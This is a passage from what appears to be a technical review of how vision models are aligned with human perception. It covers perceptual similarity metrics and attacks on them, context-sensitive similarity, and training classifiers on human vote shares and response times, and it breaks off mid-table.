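LPIPS also handles small shifts better than pixel distance. Ghildyal and Liu shifted the distorted patches in BAPPS by one pixel but not the originals. The L2 distance reversed its ranking on 12.3% of trials and LPIPS on 6.8%. Changing the network's architecture, partly by adding filters that blur its internal signals, reduced LPIPS's rate to 3.5%. The reversals may fall mostly on pairs that are hard to rank anyway, because *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found that shifts of a few pixels barely lowered LPIPS's agreement with people. Two hand-built metrics lost more than 7 percentage points of agreement after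 a two-pixel shift.

### The Watson model

*A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (Czolbe, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes Andrew Watson's 1993 model, which is built from facts about eyesight instead of features learned from photographs. The model cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform grey to fine stripes. A table gives each pattern a threshold T, which is low if people are sensitive to changes in that pattern.

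Two corrections adjust the thresholds to the picture. People notice a given change less in a bright area, so the model multiplies T by the block's brightness relative to the whole picture, raised to the power 0.649. A block twice as bright as average gets a threshold 57% higher. People also notice a change less if the pattern is already strong. If C is the pattern's strength and T_L the threshold after the brightness correction, the final threshold is

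S = max(T_L, |C|^0.7 × T_L^0.3)

With T_L = 2 and C = 100, S is 30.9. A change of 10 counts as 10/30.9, or 0.32. If the pattern were absent from the block, S would be 2 and the same change would count as 5. This is why noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. The model combines all these ratios by raising each to the fourth power, adding the results and taking the fourth root.

Czolbe and colleagues modified the model to tolerate small shifts and handle colour, then fitted its parameters to BAPPS. The modified model has fewer than 150 fitted parameters, compared with more than 1,000 fitted weights in LPIPS. It predicted human choices considerably better than L2 or SSIM, but less well than LPIPS.

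The order changed when Czolbe and colleagues used the metrics to train image generators. The generator trained with the Watson model produced clear digits and smooth but realistic faces. With LPIPS, faces had fine detail but also strong grid-like artefacts, and one version of LPIPS led to unrecognisable digits. Czolbe and colleagues attribute this to what the underlying networks learned as classifiers. A classifier has to recognise a cat even in a noisy photograph, so it benefits from ignoring noise, and a metric built on it underestimates how much noise bothers people. A generator trained to reduce the LPIPS distance can then produce flaws that LPIPS barely penalises. They judged the generated images by eye, but the failure on digits was obvious.

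### Attacks on perceptual metrics

A learned metric has adversarial examples for much the same reason as a classifier. LPIPS is a neural network followed by a distance formula, so an attacker with its weights can calculate how each pixel affects the distance and change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the distance. These thousands of tiny effects add up, as they did in the earlier weighted sum of pixel values.

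Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 trials from BAPPS on which everyone had picked the same version. They altered that version until the metric ranked it as the worse match. Every metric they tested was vulnerable, including both learned metrics and older hand-built ones. Alterations designed for LPIPS also worked on other metrics, although the attack did not use those metrics' weights.

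Newer metrics have the same weakness. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared DreamSim, a learned metric from 2023, with LPIPS and a third metric, DISTS. It tested whether each metric rated two pieces of the same texture as closer to each other than a real piece is to a synthetic imitation. DreamSim did this most consistently. But *LipSim* (2023) reports that a tiny perturbation of the original picture halved DreamSim's accuracy on human choices, and that one four times larger reduced it to zero.

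LipSim is a metric with a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated size can change the distance it computes by more than a known bound. The guarantee holds because the network's structure limits how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. Attack size is measured in pixel distance, so the guarantee covers faint, carefully chosen noise, but a moved edge can easily fall outside it because it is a large change in pixel distance.

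No single metric has proved sufficient for measuring what people perceive. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) mentions R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS designed with attacks in mind, but still uses nine different measures to assess how visible its perturbations are, because metrics disagree on adversarial images and attackers can target any one of them. The choice of metric also affects classifiers. Some researchers use LPIPS to set the limit in adversarial training, so the limit doesn't account for visible changes that LPIPS misses.

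### Whose judgement, and in what context

People disagree in their perceptual judgements, so even a metric that nobody could attack would often have no definite human judgement to predict. On BAPPS patches from programs that sharpen blurred video, two people make the same choice only about 59% of the time after the correction for self-comparison, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula can predict the share of people who will choose each version, but it cannot predict a particular person's choice without information about that person. The repeated trials in THINGS suggest that many individual differences are stable. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies such variation by generating images near the boundaries between a network's categories to bring out differences between people.

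One person's judgement can also change with context. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a red circle is more like a red square if colour matters at the time, and more like a blue circle if shape does. This makes similarity hard to represent with a single distance. A dog resembles a horse-drawn cart because both pictures contain an animal, and the cart resembles a canoe because both are vehicles. If each of those distances is 1, the distance from dog to canoe can be at most 2 in ordinary geometry, although the two have almost nothing in common. The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected geometric theories of similarity in 1977, partly because judgements depend on context. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that geometry works well if the weight of each feature can change with the context.

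Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model along Nosofsky's lines. It receives three pictures and a fourth as context, and predicts which of the three is the odd one out. A network first turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers, which a learned transformation adjusts and scales to length one. The similarity of pictures i and j in context c is then

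s_ij|c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where x_i and x_j are the two lists and A_c is a table of weights calculated from the context picture. With all weights equal, this is the ordinary dot product. Training uses the same loss as for other odd-one-out choices, with penalties for moving too far from the original network.

In a simplified version with two features, "animal" and "vehicle", the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the horse-drawn cart is (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the context is a deer and the weight on "animal" doubles, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.2 and the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues' model made the same switch on real pictures of these objects with a deer as context, and its answer matched the human choice.

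Across six networks, adding context improved accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points. In a version of DINOv2 (a network that learned without labels) already adjusted to human similarity judgements, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%.

The way the researchers built the trials may exaggerate this gain. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues then turned these choices into odd-one-out trials by combining the two picked pictures with an unpicked one, which they counted as the odd one out, and using the central picture as context. A model that receives the context picture can therefore find the odd one out by choosing the picture least like the context, even if the context doesn't change how similar the other three look to one another. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their construction assumes the two picked pictures are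 more similar to each other than to the unpicked one. The result shows that the context picture helps to predict the choice, but it is weaker evidence that context changes how similar the pictures look.

### Visual detail and broad meaning

"Similar" can refer to fine visual detail or to broad meaning. Two butterfly species may differ only in their markings. A buffalo and a spider look nothing alike, but both are animals and grass is not. A network that matches people's judgements on one kind of similarity may not match them on the other.

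*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared how easily people could understand the visual features learned by six vision transformers. Participants saw pictures in which a feature was strongly present, with the relevant regions highlighted. They either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Models that agreed more with people on broad similarity, as measured on THINGS, had features that were easier to locate (a rank correlation of 0.84) and to describe (0.85). Agreement on fine visual similarity was not significantly related to how easily people could locate or describe features, and on one dataset the correlations were negative, at −0.41 and −0.47.

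With only six networks, one unusual model could change these correlations substantially. On Levels, another dataset of human similarity judgements, the correlations for broad similarity were positive but not statistically significant. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a metric for visual detail can stand in for human similarity judgements in general. Because BAPPS uses tiny patches, a high score on it does not show that a metric captures broad similarities, such as the one between a buffalo and a spider.

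### Perturbations that affect people

Using human perception as a fixed standard for adversarial examples assumes that the perturbations don't affect it. Elsayed and colleagues tested this assumption on 38 people. They altered photographs so that ten networks would all mistake one category for another, such as cats for dogs. To make the networks' input more like a person's, they added a layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted further processing, and participants chose between two categories.

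People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, but the alterations could simply have made the pictures less clear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. These reduced accuracy less, though the difference was only marginally significant for pictures of spiders and snakes. In another test, both available answers were wrong, so a person might see a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's target category significantly more often than chance, which loss of clarity alone cannot explain.

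The perturbations were large enough to notice, at 32/255 in the main test and 40/255 in the test with no right answer. When people had longer to look, the true category was obvious in most cases. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) describes later experiments with much smaller perturbations. People saw two pictures, neither of a cat, and were asked which looked more like one. One picture had a perturbation that made networks classify it as a cat, and the other had a perturbation towards a different category. A perturbation of 2/255 shifted people's choices by 2 to 3%, and larger ones had a larger effect.

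That is smaller than the 4/255 in the photograph example. An attack of this size affects people only slightly but can make a classifier fail outright, so people and machines still differ greatly. But a change can influence people's choices even if they would struggle to point it out. A formula fitted to answers about whether two pictures look the same could therefore give the original and changed pictures a distance of zero, while one fitted to forced choices should not.

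### Whether distance functions are hard

Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of a cat so that it looks like a dog even after a long look. They counted "dog" as a mistake because the original photograph showed a cat, but they acknowledged that it is hard to say what such an image shows. This problem also came up in a forum debate about whether distances between concepts can be defined at all, where *Distance Functions are Hard*, by the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky, used adversarial examples as one of several cases. To prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples near a given picture, one must state exactly which changes are small. If "small" means that the picture still shows the same thing, the distance function has to contain an account of human concepts, which is the difficult part of the original problem.

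A commenter objected that the examples showed only that hand-coded rules are brittle, since developers had successfully trained face recognition systems with learned distances between faces. Another replied that specifying a good distance is not much easier than specifying a good training objective, and that it was still unclear how much more data would help. Grue_Slinky then narrowed the claim, saying that learning a distance can be a practical solution, but that fully specifying one is hard and people often fail to notice how hard.

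The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that hand-coded metrics are worse at predicting ordinary judgements. On BAPPS, learned metrics beat L2 and SSIM by about ten percentage points on artificial distortions and about five on the outputs of real programs. But learned metrics can be brittle too. LPIPS fails under attack, and the mostly hand-built Watson model worked better for training image generators. A proof of robustness also needs an explicit definition of a small change, and a metric that attackers can fool is a poor definition.

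A classifier can learn from human judgements without anyone writing down the rule behind them. Cross-entropy needs people's answers only for the pictures in the training set.

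## Training on the spread of human labels

The names people give a training picture are the easiest human answers to collect. A developer can use the shares of people who chose each name as the target in place of a one-hot label, without changing the loss or the network.

### The CIFAR-10H experiments

In the founding study, Peterson and colleagues collected the 511,400 judgements in CIFAR-10H to test this idea. They trained eight convolutional networks of different designs on the vote shares and, separately, on the original one-hot labels. Because people had labelled CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the researchers used those for training and tested the networks on the 50,000 pictures normally used for training. They did each training run ten times, leaving out a different 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures each time.

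They also tested the networks on increasingly unfamiliar pictures, expecting the votes to help most there. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, contained shrunken ImageNet photographs of things only loosely related to the ten categories, such as a gazelle for "deer" and a zebra for "horse". These are the averages over the eight networks, with cross-entropy measured against the correct one-hot label:

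| | Original labels | Human vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy on ImageNet-Far | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the vote shares for every network on every test set. Cross-entropy fell much more, by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. Most of that fall probably comes from lower confidence in wrong answers. If a network raises the probability of the correct category from 1% to 10%, its loss falls from 4.6 to 2.3, even though its answer may still be wrong. The networks trained on votes were far less confident than the others when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second choices also matched people's about 5% more often.

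### Soft labels without people

Any soft label discourages extreme confidence, so these gains might have little to do with human perception. To check, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on the usual 50,000 pictures and trained them further on the 9,000, using several kinds of label.

One alternative was mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportion. A pixel-by-pixel blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. Another gave every cat picture the same target, the human votes averaged over the whole class, even if a particular cat looked like a dog. The researchers also tried drawing one human vote as a one-hot label each time a picture came up, which on average is equivalent to using the vote shares.

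The table gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) for two of the eight networks, measured against human votes on held-out pictures and against the correct labels of CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 newer pictures of the same kind.

| Labels in the extra training | VGG, human votes | VGG, newer pictures | PyramidNet, human votes | PyramidNet, newer pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
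| Original labels | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Class averages | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Vote shares | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Sampled votes | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

A network's cross-entropy against the human votes cannot reach zero, because it includes the entropy of the votes themselves. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) reports both cross-entropy and KL divergence for networks tested on CIFAR-10H, so the entropy, which is the difference between them, is about 0.15. Subtracting it from PyramidNet's cross-entropy leaves an avoidable error of about 0.36 after training on the original labels and 0.13 after training on the vote shares.

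The results on the newer pictures are less clear. Training on class averages worked nearly as well as training on each picture's own vote shares for VGG, and slightly better for PyramidNet. Much of the benefit on these pictures may therefore come from learning which classes generally resemble each other, such as cats and dogs. Learning this requires only ten targets, one per class, rather than ten thousand.

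Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a more recent comparison, training a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures and testing it on the other 2,000. They included label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the labelled category and spreads it evenly over all the categories. With ten categories and 5% smoothing, the target for a picture of a cat is 0.955 for cat and 0.005 for each other category, so dog and truck get the same probability. They also measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the pictures where it gives its answer a probability of 80%.

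| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.63 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.55 |
| Vote shares | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.51 |
| Sampled votes | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.51 |

Mixup had the highest accuracy and needs no human votes, so it is the cheaper and better option for a developer who cares only about the top answer. But its calibration error was about five times that of training on the vote shares. Human votes seem to be most useful for training a network to give lower confidence when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

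Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also trained networks on votes they had shuffled between pictures, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing. The shuffling changed most pictures' top label as well as the spread of the other votes, so the drop is weak evidence that the spread has to match the picture. A better test would keep each picture's top label and shuffle only the other votes.

Soft labels can also come from another network. In ordinary distillation, a "student" network trains on the probabilities that a "teacher" network produces. Peterson and colleagues tested a possible teacher, without training a student, by averaging the predictions of all eight networks before their extra training. The average had a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the human votes, which was better than any of the eight networks alone but worse than VGG or PyramidNet after training on votes. The comparison with VGG and PyramidNet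 somewhat favours the votes, since the averaged networks had never trained on the extra 9,000 pictures. Still, the averaged networks had learned from one-hot labels, and the similarities they had learned between categories might not match those that people perceive.

### Resistance to attack

Peterson and colleagues also concluded that human labels make networks more robust to adversarial attacks. They used two attacks, both of which could change each pixel by at most 4/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, then moves every pixel by the full limit in that direction in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the directions each time and staying within the limit.

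Under the FGSM attack, accuracy averaged over the eight networks was 20.8% after extra training on the original labels and 24.5% after training on vote shares. Accuracy was higher with vote shares for five networks, lower for two and the same for one. The biggest gains were from 17% to 29% and from 24% to 35%. Cross-entropy after the attack roughly halved, even for VGG, whose accuracy rose only from 7% to 8%.

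PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for the networks trained on the original labels and to 1% for those trained on votes. An accuracy of 1% is almost no adversarial robustness. The loss rose more slowly for the networks trained on votes, and Peterson and colleagues argue that attacking them therefore takes more effort. But the slower rise is weak evidence of resistance, because a network that is less confident in general will also have a lower loss when an attack succeeds.

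No published work appears to have tested networks trained on human vote shares against later, stronger attacks. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which *Soften to Defend* (2024) describes as the most reliable test of robustness to date. At the limit of 4/255, a stronger attack could only lower the remaining 1%. Some gain might remain at a smaller limit, but Peterson and colleagues tested no limit below 4/255.

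Label smoothing gives another reason for doubt. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that it improved robustness to several attacks, including FGSM. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that this protection was incomplete and that attacks could succeed by taking larger steps or restarting from different points. An attack that follows the slope of the loss can stall where the slope is misleading, even if a successful perturbation is close by. Training on human votes might also make a model look more robust under FGSM than it is, and the PGD result suggests that it did.

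Soft labels may still help when added to adversarial training. *Soften to Defend* reports gains under AutoAttack from combining the two, but its soft labels came from the network being trained, so the result isn't evidence that soft labels from humans would help.

### Asking each person for probabilities

A vote records only a person's first choice. If everyone who sees a picture is 51% sure that it shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows an automobile, everyone votes "truck", and the vote shares show none of this uncertainty. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, use this example to argue for asking people how sure they are.

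Collins and colleagues recruited 248 people to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, most of them chosen because the CIFAR-10H votes were split. Each person named the most probable category and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any categories that the picture definitely did not show. The researchers spread the leftover probability over the categories that the person did not rule out. For example, if someone answered 70% truck and 20% automobile and ruled out every other category except ship, the label put the remaining 10% on ship. The researchers then averaged the labels from the roughly six people who saw each picture.

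To test these labels, they trained three networks on 7,000 pictures, varying the labels on only 900 and keeping the original one-hot labels on the other 6,100. Average cross-entropy against held-out CIFAR-10H votes was 2.03 with the original labels on all the pictures, 1.33 with CIFAR-10H vote shares on the 900, and 1.37 with the new labels on the 900. The new labels, based on probabilities from six people per picture, were therefore about as useful as vote shares from 51 people per picture.

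A control in the same experiment makes the gains from both methods look less impressive. Labels that gave every category the same probability, and so contained no information about the picture, reduced the cross-entropy to 1.60, achieving about 60% of the improvement from the CIFAR-10H votes. Most of the 900 pictures were ambiguous, so training the network to be unsure about them was enough to produce much of the improvement. The human labels reduced the cross-entropy further, but by less than a comparison with one-hot labels alone would suggest.

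Label smoothing also did well in this experiment. Tested against CIFAR-10H votes, models trained with it were slightly better calibrated than models trained on either kind of human label, and had a lower loss after an FGSM attack. On 100 harder held-out pictures with the new labels, cross-entropy was 2.67 for smoothing, 2.46 for CIFAR-10H votes and 2.36 for the stated probabilities, though the margins of error for smoothing and the stated probabilities overlap. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, smoothing led to much worse calibration than human votes. One likely reason the two experiments differ is that smoothing changed every training label, whereas Collins and colleagues had human soft labels for only 900 of the 7,000 pictures.

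Stated probabilities had a clearer advantage when only one person labelled each picture, because a single vote is a one-hot label. In that case, the loss after an FGSM attack was 12.6 with stated probabilities and 19.2 with single votes. Collins and colleagues suggest that this could matter in medicine, where recruiting many qualified people is hard.

### Softness or corrected labels

Asking many people about a picture can also correct its label. If the original label says "cat" and 40 of 50 people say "dog", training on the votes gives the network better information than training on the original label, even if the soft label is no better than a one-hot "dog". Peterson and colleagues compared vote shares with the original labels, so their result could combine the effect of correcting labels with the effect of including the spread of votes.

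Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio separated the two in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026). They used about 3,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and about 2,500 synthetic digits that a network had made by blending two digits, such as a 4 and a 9. Another network had supplied the original soft labels for the synthetic digits. The researchers deliberately included many difficult pictures from both sources.

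The 480 participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits on every picture they saw, and each picture received about six annotations. In the main version of the soft labels, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's scores are scaled to sum to 1. Someone who answers "yes" to the digit 1 and "unsure" to the digit 7 therefore contributes 0.67 to the first and 0.33 to the second. The label is the average over everyone who saw the picture. The most popular answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST digits and about a third of the synthetic ones.

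The control was a one-hot label for the new majority answer. Any gain from replacing the original label with the majority label comes from correcting the label, and any further gain from using the soft label comes from the spread of human answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of LeNet, the most capable of three small networks, counting the human majority answer as correct.

| Test pictures | Original labels | Human majority | Human soft labels |
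|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, people unanimous | 93.9 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| MNIST, people divided | 73.9 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| Synthetic, people unanimous | 77.7 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| Synthetic, people divided | 56.3 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

Correcting the labels made almost no difference for MNIST, whose labels were already good. For the synthetic digits, it added 9 to 15 percentage points on pictures that people labelled unanimously, depending on the network, but at most 4.4 on pictures they disagreed about. Soft labels added another 4 to 7 points on the synthetic digits and 1 to 5 on MNIST. When people are unanimous, the soft label is the same as the majority label, so the gain from soft labels on unanimous test pictures must come from what the network learned during training from pictures people disagreed about.

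These differences rest on little data. The synthetic test set has only 373 pictures, and people were unanimous on about a fifth of the synthetic digits, so a 4-point difference on those is about three pictures. Pavlovic and colleagues ran each experiment six times with different random starting points, and describe many of the MNIST gains as modest relative to the variation between runs.

The type of label had a larger effect on how closely the network's probabilities matched people's. On divided MNIST digits, LeNet's KL divergence from the human soft labels was 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 on the majority labels and 0.67 on the soft labels. On divided synthetic digits, the figures were 1.61, 0.91 and 0.48. Some advantage was to be expected, because training on soft labels directly reduces this divergence for the training pictures, but the network had not seen the test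 pictures in training. On unanimous MNIST digits, the three kinds of label gave almost the same result. LeNet's confidence also followed human doubt more closely after training on soft labels. On MNIST, the correlation between its confidence about a picture and the share of people who were unsure about it was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels.

The synthetic digits also show that soft labels from a network can fail badly. LeNet trained on these labels was right on 88% of the divided pictures when scored against the network-made labels, but on only 56% when scored against the human majority. One-hot human labels worked better. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be specific to the way these digits were made, but it fits the earlier finding that CLIP's probabilities did not make a student network more robust. They also cite work in which people did not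 label mixup pictures in proportion to the blend.

Digits are much simpler than photographs, so the CIFAR-10H gain is worth checking for the same problem. Peterson and colleagues did not train a network on majority votes as a control, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did. Replacing the majority votes with vote shares raised accuracy by 1.2 points, about as much as Peterson and colleagues gained over the original labels. Corrected labels therefore probably don't explain most of the CIFAR-10H gain.

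### Perception or carelessness

Human votes are useful as a record of perception only if people disagree because of what they see, and some may have clicked the wrong button. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) estimates that about 5% of single CIFAR-10H votes are wrong, compared with about 18% in CIFAR-10N, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10 pictures. CIFAR-10H excluded people who failed checks on obvious pictures, whereas CIFAR-10N included work of moderate accuracy and its labellers were rewarded for labelling more. Much of the disagreement in a dataset can evidently come from how the labelling task was run.

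All 51 voters agreed on 35.7% of the pictures in CIFAR-10H. If people made careless slips on 5% of pictures at random, regardless of content, all 51 would agree on only 7% of them (0.95 to the power of 51). Random slips can therefore account for at most about 2% of votes, so more than half of the wrong votes must depend on the picture. Peterson and colleagues likewise found most of the disagreement in about 30% of the pictures.

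Classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures that people disagree about, which suggests that the disagreement doesn't come only from bored or careless labelling. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found more human disagreement about pictures that classifiers got wrong, with both ordinary and adversarial training. In Pavlovic and colleagues' data, people also took longer over digits that more of them were unsure about, whereas careless people would be more likely to rush. The correlations were 0.40 for MNIST and 0.49 for the synthetic digits.

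Even when disagreement depends on the picture, it may not be perceptual. Two people may see a pickup equally clearly but differ over whether to call it an automobile or a truck. A soft label records this disagreement in the same way as doubt about a blurry shape.

### The cost of more votes

Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 people $1.50 each to label pictures, about $3,900 in total or 39 cents per picture. At that rate, labelling the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet would cost about half a million dollars. They note that developers often spend a comparable amount on computing power to find a more accurate network. But people would take much longer to choose among 1,000 categories than among ten, and they would disagree less about sharp photographs.

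Asking for probabilities reduces the number of people needed but not necessarily the total time. Collins and colleagues' participants took a median of 32 seconds per picture, compared with 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote, so six people needed 192 seconds per picture and 51 voters needed 92. The CIFAR-10H figure leaves out the practice phase. Participants in that study spent an average of 15 minutes on 200 pictures, or 4.5 seconds each, so the true comparison is uncertain. Asking six people only for the most probable category and its probability would take an estimated 77 seconds, and it worked nearly as well.

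Fewer votes per picture may be enough. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller datasets by drawing a few votes per picture from the CIFAR-10H vote shares. Training on the average of five votes gave a cross-entropy of 0.59 against the full set of votes, compared with 0.73 for majority labels and 0.51 for all the votes, so a tenth of the votes gave about two thirds of the improvement. Using the five votes one at a time as one-hot labels gave 0.56, but the difference from averaging was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer could also collect a few votes for every picture and ask for more only where people disagree.

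The same money could instead buy labels for new pictures. Peterson and colleagues' networks reached 84.5% accuracy after training on 9,000 pictures with about 51 votes each, or roughly 460,000 votes. Chen and colleagues' baseline network reached 92.4% with 50,000 pictures and one label each. The networks differ, but the gap of about 8 points is much larger than the one point that the extra votes added. If only accuracy matters and more pictures are available, labelling them is the better use of the money. Extra votes make more sense when pictures are scarce, or when people will rely on the classifier's probabilities as well as its top answer.

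## Training on response times and on the image regions people use

Vote shares record which names people choose, but not how long they take or which parts of the picture they rely on. Some researchers add response times to the training loss as a measure of difficulty. Others ask people to mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it, and penalise a network for relying on other parts.

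### From response times to a penalty

Dulay and colleagues turn the average response time r for a picture into a penalty

z = m − r

where m is the longest time in the dataset. If the network's top answer is wrong, its loss on that picture becomes

L = −c × z × log p

where p is the probability of the correct category and c is a constant, set to 0.5. If the top answer is right, the loss is the usual −log p.

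*Parameterizing Psychophysics in a Neural Network* (Dulay, 2021) reports response times from about 1 to 30 seconds in a similar task. Suppose m is 30 seconds, and people need 2 seconds for a clearly written character and 26 for a smudged one. Subtracting these times from m gives penalties of 28 and 4. Dulay and colleagues rescale the penalties to the range of typical loss values, and dividing by 7 would give 4 and 0.57. If the network gets both characters wrong and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, cross-entropy is 1.61 for each. The psychophysical loss is 0.5 × 4 × 1.61 = 3.22 for the easy character and 0.5 × 0.57 × 1.61 = 0.46 for the hard one. The slopes change in the same proportion, so training corrects the easy mistake seven times as strongly. With this scale, the hard mistake also counts for less than in ordinary training.

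The penalty has an effect because it multiplies the loss. Dulay's early code instead added it to every category's logit. That multiplies all the exponentials in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels out, so the probabilities don't change.

Dulay and colleagues tested the loss on 100 kinds of handwritten character with 40 images each. They timed people on four versions of the same-or-different task, with 1,000 participants per version, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set of times. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to about 8 percentage points. The smallest gain came from the version in which people answered with a mouse and weren't told to be quick, which fits the idea that better measurements help more. Using people's accuracy instead of their response times rarely helped.

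### Face detection and handwriting

Scheirer, Anthony and colleagues began this approach in *Perceptual Annotation* (2014). They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to separate image patches with a face from patches without one. Its usual loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is positive on the correct side of the boundary and grows with distance from it. For patches with human measurements, they added a penalty c whenever s was below 1, making the loss 1 − s + c, where c was either people's accuracy on that patch or their response time.

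The measurements came from volunteers on a psychology website. In one test, 3,250 people saw pictures for 50 milliseconds each and said whether each contained a face, giving 337,932 answers about 4,255 pictures. In another, 410 people looked for a partly covered face among patterned backgrounds. The researchers then trained classifiers on 200 patches from FDDB, a standard collection for face detection, and 100 patches with human measurements. The added loss term raised accuracy in every comparison. When used to filter the output of an older face detector, the new classifier gave the best published results on FDDB at the time.

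It is less clear that the human measurements caused the improvement. If the researchers used the raw values, the two versions of the cost should favour opposite kinds of picture, because accuracy is high for easy pictures and response time is high for hard ones. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly. Perhaps any extra cost on those 100 patches would have helped. Scheirer and colleagues could have tested this by giving all of them the same cost, but they report no such comparison.

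Grieggs, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Handwritten Document Transcription*, used human response times to train neural networks that read lines of handwriting. Graduate students typed out lines of English and French while software timed their keystrokes. For ninth-century Latin manuscripts, the researchers needed readers trained in old scripts. In a pilot, a reader who didn't know Latin got 35% of the characters wrong.

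The usual loss for this task is the negative log probability of the correct text. Grieggs and colleagues add ε × z, where ε is the share of characters the network gets wrong and z is the same penalty as before. Like accuracy used as a loss, the added term as printed provides no gradient for training, because ε changes only in jumps. The software may have applied the penalty differently.

Networks trained with response times nevertheless made fewer character errors on the test lines in 40 of 44 comparisons. Each comparison used two networks of the same kind with the same starting weights, one trained with the times and one without. The researchers tested three kinds of network and had times for 35% of the training lines in IAM, an English collection, 12% in RIMES, a French one, and all 1,479 Latin training lines. For one network on RIMES, the average error fell from 7.5% to 6.3%, but all the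 other average gains were below one percentage point. Chance is unlikely to explain 40 out of 44, but this does not establish that the times had to belong to the right lines.

### Rejecting unknown objects

A classifier in ordinary use will receive images of objects from categories that were not in its training data. Open-set recognition requires it to label objects from the training categories and reject all others as unknown. Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, used 293 ImageNet categories for training and held back 42 as unknowns.

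The researchers collected 211,074 response times. In each question, people saw five pictures of one category and searched a second row, from left to right, for the first picture of the same category. After data cleaning, 12,428 training pictures from 40 categories had an average response time. These averages are probably quite noisy measures of difficulty. A picture at the right-hand end of the row takes longer to reach even if it is easy to recognise. Each average also rests on only about ten answers, perhaps from two questions.

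The network, Multi-Scale DenseNet, has five classifiers at increasing depths. A picture can leave at the first one that is confident enough, so the network has a kind of response time of its own. Huang and colleagues sorted the human times into five groups, from fastest to slowest, and gave each group a target exit:

L = cross-entropy + |target exit − actual exit|

A picture that took people 5.5 seconds has exit 2 as its target, and the loss rises by 2 if the picture leaves at exit 4 instead. In testing, the researchers count a picture as unknown if no exit's confidence is high enough.

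The table gives the percentage of test images the network got right, with standard errors over five runs. The "earlier penalty" is the one from the handwriting work.

| Loss | Known categories | Unknown categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.7 ± 7.8 | 21.1 ± 0.6 |
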